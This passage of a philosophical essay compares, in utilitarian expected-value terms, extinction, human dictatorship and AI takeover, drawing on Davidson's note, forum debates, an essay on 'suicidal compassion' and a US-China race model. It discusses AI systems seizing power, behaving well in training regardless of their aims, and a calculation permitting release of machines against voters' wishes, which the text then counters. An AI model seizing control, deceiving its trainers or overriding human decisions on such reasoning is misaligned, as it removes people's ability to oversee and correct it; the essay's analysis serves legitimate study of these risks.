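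Shulman and Thornley argue that such a policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as the extreme one, because the most effective measures are also good value for people alive today, and later measures have less risk left to remove. In their example, an engineered disease has a 10% chance of spreading widely and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, but halving the second after the first removes only a quarter of a point. Citizens may also be willing to pay something for people not yet born. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually for refuges where survivors could rebuild after a disaster.

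This test does not support accepting a dictator for a small gain in safety. At $7 million a life, a 0.055-point reduction in the risk of death is worth $3,850 to each citizen, and few people would sell their own freedom and their descendants' for that. But the $7 million figure comes from choices about small risks, so we cannot use it to estimate what people would give up to escape certain death. In the asteroid case, a majority might well vote for the dictator. Even then, his regime would not be democratically acceptable in Shulman and Thornley's sense, because a democratic government could adopt it but would no longer exist to maintain it.

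Shulman and Thornley think that people who care about the distant future should commit to this compromise in private as well as in public, and not push for more once they have influence. One reason is respect for what other citizens want. Another is that people who suspect them of planning to impose heavy burdens later will keep them out of power now, which would be worse for both present and future generations. The compromise is easy to recommend while cheap measures are available. If the only way to prevent extinction were something most citizens would never accept, the two policies would no longer reduce the risk by similar amounts, and a utilitarian would have to decide how much risk to accept rather than act without citizens' consent.

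## How does the argument apply to takeover by people or by AI?

Many people who work on AI think the world could face a set of outcomes this century similar to those in the imagined case of the man who owns the only rockets. A leader or small group might use AI systems to seize power everywhere and then keep it, because machines that never disobey could replace the soldiers and officials that past dictators relied on. AI systems might also seize power for themselves if their developers fail at alignment, which means getting AI systems to have the aims and accept the limits that people intend. An AI takeover might leave people alive under the machines' rule or kill them all.

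The human dictatorship still has value d. Let m be the value of a future that AI systems control, whether or not any humans survive in it. A utilitarian needs a reason to treat m as 0, though people often do, as if a takeover by AI were the same as extinction by an asteroid.

### What are AI successors worth?

An asteroid that killed everyone could leave the Earth empty, but AI systems that did so would still be here afterwards and might build a civilisation that lasted for millions of years. Total utilitarians do not care which species a happy being belongs to, or whether it has a body. If the machines had lives worth living, the end of *Homo sapiens* would not be the kind of extinction that scores 0. In principle, m could be greater than 1 if machines could turn energy into happiness more efficiently than people can.

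Many theories of consciousness explain it by the way a mind processes information and do not limit it to living tissue. Octopuses and humans both appear to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a very simple animal that lived more than 500 million years ago. This suggests that consciousness may develop fairly easily in complex minds. AI systems also would not need aims that people find worthwhile in order to feel pleasure. Someone can take real pleasure in completing a stamp collection, and an AI system might take real pleasure in something stranger.

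On the other hand, the abilities that would let a machine defeat humanity may not require consciousness at all, in which case the result would be Bostrom's flourishing civilisation with nobody in it. Conscious machines could also be miserable. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the successors are conscious and that, if they are, their civilisation is equally likely to be worth 0.2 or −0.1. Then

m = 0.4 × (0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.02

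This is twice the value of a dictatorship with a d of 0.01, so a totalist should rank rule by AI above that dictatorship, even though there is an 80% chance that the AI civilisation would have zero or negative value.

A human dictator could also fill the world with digital minds, to work for him or keep him company, and their welfare would count towards d. If both futures contained equally many digital minds with the same welfare, those minds would not affect the ranking. A totalist who relies on the welfare of AI successors must therefore show that they would be happier or more numerous without a human in charge.

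She also has a reason to wait. Nobody could undo a takeover by machines that turned out to feel nothing, but if people stay free and later discover that machines can have wonderful lives, they can still create such machines. This argument is weaker if people would never want to do so, and most people show little interest in filling space with happy machines. For someone who counts only the people who will exist whatever we choose, the lives of AI successors do not compensate at all for the deaths of everyone alive.

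### The Existential Choices debate

According to *Existential Choices Debate Week*, EA Forum users debated from 17 to 23 March 2025 whether, at the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of "our extinction" than to increase "the value of futures where we survive". A footnote defined "our" as Earth-originating intelligent life, so a world where AI systems killed everyone and built a civilisation could count as one where we survive. MacAskill warned that this definition would confuse people because it classed most AI safety work, including work to stop AI from killing everyone, as improving the future.

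In *Discussion Thread*, Tremlett (2025) gathered voters' reasons. William Kiely thought the footnote changed the meaning of the question so much that he ignored it. Tremlett then considered counting an AI takeover as extinction only when the machines had no moral value. Owen Cotton-Barratt disliked putting a judgement about value into the definition, since people might never agree on which worlds qualified. Giving a future under AI takeover its own value, m, avoids the dispute over the definition, though people still have to estimate m.

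The round-up posted afterwards, *Best of*, shows the final vote as an image. The vote would be hard to interpret anyway, because Kiely and others were answering different questions.

One voter, finm, put the chance of total extinction this century well below 1%. Even if the chance were 1%, eliminating it would raise the expected value of the future by only about 1%, the same as improving the average surviving future from 10% to 10.1% of the best feasible one. Another voter, Buck, thought improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Someone who holds both views still has to estimate how much a given effort would achieve if spent on preventing extinction or on improving the futures in which we survive.

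Others questioned whether survival was worth much. A user called JackM saw digital minds as the main thing at stake and, like Brauner and Grosse-Holz, feared that people might use them as they use farmed animals. Dylan Richardson replied that a mind built to be useful might find being useful blissful. Ozzie Gooen worried, more practically, that improving the future by one's own standards can mean competing with others for shares of it. If utilitarians secure another 5% of the universe for their aims, other people have that much less for theirs.

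In *jackva's Quick takes*, the forum user jackva thought the debate was a mistake. Publicly weighing extinction against other losses makes participants look out of touch and loses them allies, jackva argued, and few projects clearly help prevent one and not the other. This is a reasonable complaint about much of AI safety, where the same work can prevent both human deaths and a bad future. It is less convincing when the goals conflict, as when a government considers concentrating power to prevent a disaster.

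### Would a human ruler be worse?

People who want to prevent takeovers also need to know which kind would be worse. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that a takeover by AI would be less bad than one by people, though he calls the piece a rough research note and is not very confident in its argument.

Davidson first compares average people with average AI systems. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from behaving badly when nobody is watching. Developers can reward AI systems for being honest and kind, and can monitor them far more closely than any society monitors its members. Davidson finds present systems nicer than most people, but admits that future ones may be different, because developers will increasingly train them on automated tasks that reward success, such as writing software. These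 systems might use the future for something almost worthless to people, but he expects some of their training in kindness to survive and produce a good deal of value.

Average people do not seize the world, however, so the comparison should be between the people and the AI systems that would. Even if AI systems have better values on average, those that seize power may have worse values than the humans who do, because AI values are harder to predict. Suppose we score values so that higher is better, and the scores follow a bell curve for each group. Humans average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and AI systems average 60 with a standard deviation of 30. If only those who score below 30 seize power, the humans who do so have an average score of about 26 and the AI systems about 14.

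Davidson then corrects this picture. Whether someone seizes power depends less on how good their goals are than on whether they respect laws and other people's freedom while pursuing them. An AI system with admirable goals might take over because its developers failed to make it accept human control. If willingness to seize power were unrelated to the scores, the averages would stay at 60 and 50. If half of all takeovers followed each pattern, the averages would be nearly equal, at about 37 for AI and 38 for humans. Much of the disagreement about Davidson's conclusion is about how closely bad goals and willingness to seize power are correlated.

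A human who seizes power may also be very unlike most people. Davidson expects such a person to be unusually self-obsessed, probably with what psychologists call the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness. But he adds that many such people behave badly to get ahead, and an unchallenged ruler with unlimited wealth would have less reason to do so.

Cruelty for its own sake could matter most. Humans sometimes want revenge or enjoy hurting people, and Davidson thinks AI systems are less likely to. Suppose the future under a human ruler would typically be worth 0.1, but there is a 1% chance that he creates a hell worth −10. The expected value of his rule is 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.01 × 10, or −0.001. Rule by an indifferent AI, worth 0.02, would be better, even though the typical future under a human is worth five times as much. A negative utilitarian would give the risk of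 cruelty even more weight.

Finally, Davidson thinks an AI system able to take over would be too intelligent to make the worst mistakes, such as mishandling threats from rivals, while a human might make them. This seems less important than he suggests, because a human who had used AI to conquer the world would presumably still have its advice. Davidson accepts that a human who followed that advice could do as well as the AI, but the danger is that a ruler would be too proud to listen.

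### What a takeover would tell us about the machines

Davidson also posted *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong, where readers disputed his optimism about AI values. In one influential reply, which later comments credit to the user evhub, the commenter agrees with Davidson if alignment is easy but disagrees if it is hard. Training that rewards results rather than good behaviour makes the hard case more likely. A takeover would be evidence about which case we are in.

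Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and an AI takeover has a 5% chance if it is easy and a 45% chance if it is hard. After a takeover, the chance that alignment was hard is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. If AI rule is worth 0.5 in the easy case and nothing in the hard case, m is therefore 0.05, compared with 0.25 if we ignore what the takeover implies about alignment. This is a strong reason not to judge a future AI ruler by how pleasant today's systems are.

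Another commenter pointed out that AI systems often learn goals their trainers did not intend. A defender replied that this mainly shows that AI systems may not care about the things people tell them to care about, whereas Davidson had argued that they would care about things humans can understand. The commenter accepted the criticism. In simple cases, researchers can usually work out what a system has learned, for example that it is identifying rulers instead of tumours. But the commenter expected the goals of more complex systems to be harder to recognise, and admitted that this was only an intuition. A sufficiently capable system might also behave well during training whatever it wanted, because good behaviour would earn the reward. Its developers could then learn little from its kindness about how it would use absolute power.

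The same commenter thought AI much more likely than people to kill everyone, because hardly any competent human wants that and most human desires, whether for love or for submission, involve other people. A critic replied that no human has ever had the power to manage without everyone else. Conquerors needed soldiers and subjects, but a dictator who found AI companions more amusing might let humanity die out. Even so, a ruler who wants admirers has some reason to keep people alive that an indifferent AI lacks.

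Several readers argued that humanity could recover more easily from a human ruler than from an AI takeover, because a human can die or change his mind. Davidson's side can answer that the ruler would ask his AI systems how to become immortal and secure his rule. The chance of recovery is still the strongest consideration in favour of human rule, because even a small chance of escape can be worth more than everything else about a regime. An equal chance after an AI takeover would help just as much, but only if people survived.

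Davidson's own arguments led one reader to think that human takeover was probably better in expectation. Nobody in the discussion had evidence that could settle the matter, so the ranking of d and m should be treated as open.

Neither ranking is a reason to help anybody take over. Suppose the good future has value 1, human rule has value d = 0.1, and AI rule has value m = 0.02. Moving one percentage point of probability from AI rule to human rule then adds 0.0008 to expected value. Moving the same point to the good future adds 0.0098 if it comes from AI rule, about twelve times as much, and 0.009 if it comes from human rule. Knowing which takeover is worse still helps in deciding where to direct safety work.

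### The charge of suicidal compassion

*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, argues that total utilitarians in AI companies might be tempted to act on the value of AI successors. It starts from their view that welfare counts equally in any species. If AI systems could be far more numerous than people, and far happier on the same resources, giving them nearly everything would produce the most total welfare, and humans might have to go without.

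The AI Frontiers essay discusses a compromise from a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in which such machines get 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%. If the machines would make better use of everything, a totalist would lose at most about one part in ten thousand of the total value by leaving humans their share. But according to the essay, it is doubtful that anyone could guarantee that share. Suppose voters decide to keep people in control of society permanently. A utilitarian at an AI company might think this gives up an astronomical amount of happiness, and release machines that could take over, accepting some risk that everyone would die.

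Utilitarianism can permit releasing the machines against the voters' wishes. Suppose a future full of blissful machines has a value of 1 and human control has a value of 0.1. Suppose also that releasing the machines has a 20% chance of producing the blissful future and an 80% chance of killing everyone and leaving nothing of value. Releasing them then has an expected value of 0.2, twice that of obeying the voters. Calling this conclusion monstrous does not show that the calculation is wrong, and a maximising utilitarian who accepted these numbers could not dismiss the conclusion.

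She could still argue that human control is worth more than 0.1. If there were a 30% chance that people would later choose to create the happy machines, human control would be worth 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3, or 0.37, and she should leave the decision to them. This reply fails if human control is certain to stay as it is forever. She can then appeal to a firm rule against seizing power, and to the danger that several developers could each act alone on a mistaken estimate. Most utilitarians would probably want such a rule to cover handing power to machines as well.

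In the Existential Choices thread, John Salter thought the far future was, on its current course, worse than nothing on average, but he did not draw the conclusion feared in AI Frontiers. Greg Colbourn asked why he did not work to increase the risk of extinction, and Tremlett records his answer that it would be hard to do without breaking good rules against lying and killing. One answer is not enough to tell how others would behave, but two-level utilitarians recommend this kind of restraint.

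The essay's claims about people are weaker than its philosophical argument. It names leaders at Anthropic, an AI company, who have ties to effective altruism. Some of its evidence is marriages and a shared house, which reveal little about what anyone believes. AI Frontiers concedes that perhaps none of these people would endorse human extinction. It also cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because they believe AI will be morally superior. That would be alarming if accurate, but it is one person's estimate, and holding that belief does not make someone a utilitarian.

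The essay cites Davidson as an example of utilitarian interest in handing control to AI. He did write the words it attributes to him. The first version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* includes the sentence "Humans suck", which he dropped from the May 2025 revision. But he was comparing two disasters, as the essay partly acknowledges, and he calls AI takeover a serious risk. He also judges AI systems by ordinary human moral standards and does not propose giving power to utilitarian ones. According to the essay, the philosopher Matthew Adelstein more directly proposes handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs". Both men have worked at Forethought, which is not an AI company.

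AI Frontiers calls for the American government to eventually block utilitarian influence inside AI companies. A government that could decide which moral beliefs AI developers may hold would have some of the control that a human takeover requires. It would be safer to restrict what anyone can do alone, whatever their philosophy, for instance by requiring independent approval before a company gives an AI system more power.

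The essay's alternative is Eigenism, the view that we should care about others in proportion to how closely we are connected to them. Eigenism would protect living people from being replaced by happier machines. But it could also favour a dictator who spared everyone alive and oppressed their remote descendants, because the people choosing would have little connection to those descendants. Impartial concern for the future makes replacing humans easier to justify, but it is also one of the main reasons to object to a permanent tyranny.

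### Racing or conceding

The choice between takeovers becomes practical when two countries compete to build powerful AI. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* summed up a common argument for racing, which is that American AI must win or China will trap everyone in a totalitarian dystopia. This argument has the same form as "better dead than red", because racing raises the chance that AI systems escape control, while holding back raises the chance that a rival uses them to rule.

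Suppose a country can race an authoritarian rival, let the rival lead, or seek an agreement for both to slow down. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Policy | Good future | Rival's permanent rule | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Concede the lead | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Agreement, if it holds | 75% | 15% | 10% |

If the rival's rule is worth d and AI rule is worth m, then

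expected value of racing = 0.4 + 0.1d + 0.5m

expected value of conceding = 0.3 + 0.6d + 0.1m

Conceding is better only if d is greater than 0.2 + 0.8m. When AI takeover means extinction, m is 0, so the rival's rule must be worth more than a fifth of the good future. If d is 0.01, racing has an expected value of 0.401 and conceding 0.306, so a totalist should race despite a 50% chance of extinction. The three-outcome formula gives the same result, since conceding lowers the chance of extinction by 40 percentage points but also lowers the chance of the good future by 10 points.

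Small changes to the example reverse this. If the rival's regime had a 25% chance of eventually giving way to the good future, d would rise from 0.01 to about 0.26, and conceding would be better than racing. Racing might also produce a dictator at home. One LessWrong commenter was not confident that control of the world by the American government would be good. If 10 of the 40 percentage points for the good future went instead to a domestic dictatorship as bad as the rival's, racing and conceding would have the same 30% chance of success. The choice would then depend only on whether d was greater than m, which is the question Davidson raised.

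The numbers also depend on a rival with a comfortable lead being careful. If it rushed anyway, conceding might leave the chance of AI takeover at 50%, with a 45% chance of permanent rule by the rival and a 5% chance of the good future. Racing would then be better for any d below 1.

Similar reasoning can seem to recommend a coup. Suppose a human dictator would end the AI race safely and reduce the future's value by only a tenth, to 0.9. His rule would be better than an uncontrolled race whenever the chance of a worthless AI takeover is above 10%. For a dictatorship worth 0.01, that chance would have to exceed 99%. The prospect of a coup could also make the race more dangerous, because the winner would gain absolute power over the losers. And AI systems with aims of their own could help a person defeat his rivals and then dispose of him, turning an attempted human takeover into an AI takeover.

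An agreement looks much better than either racing or conceding in the table, but it may be hard to reach. In the version where the rival's rule is worth 0.26, racing has an expected value of about 0.43, conceding about 0.45 and a successful agreement about 0.79. If failed negotiations return both countries to the race, seeking an agreement is better than conceding when it has more than about an 8% chance of success. If the rival would use the negotiations to gain a decisive lead, the required chance would be higher, and the country would need a way to verify that both sides had slowed down.
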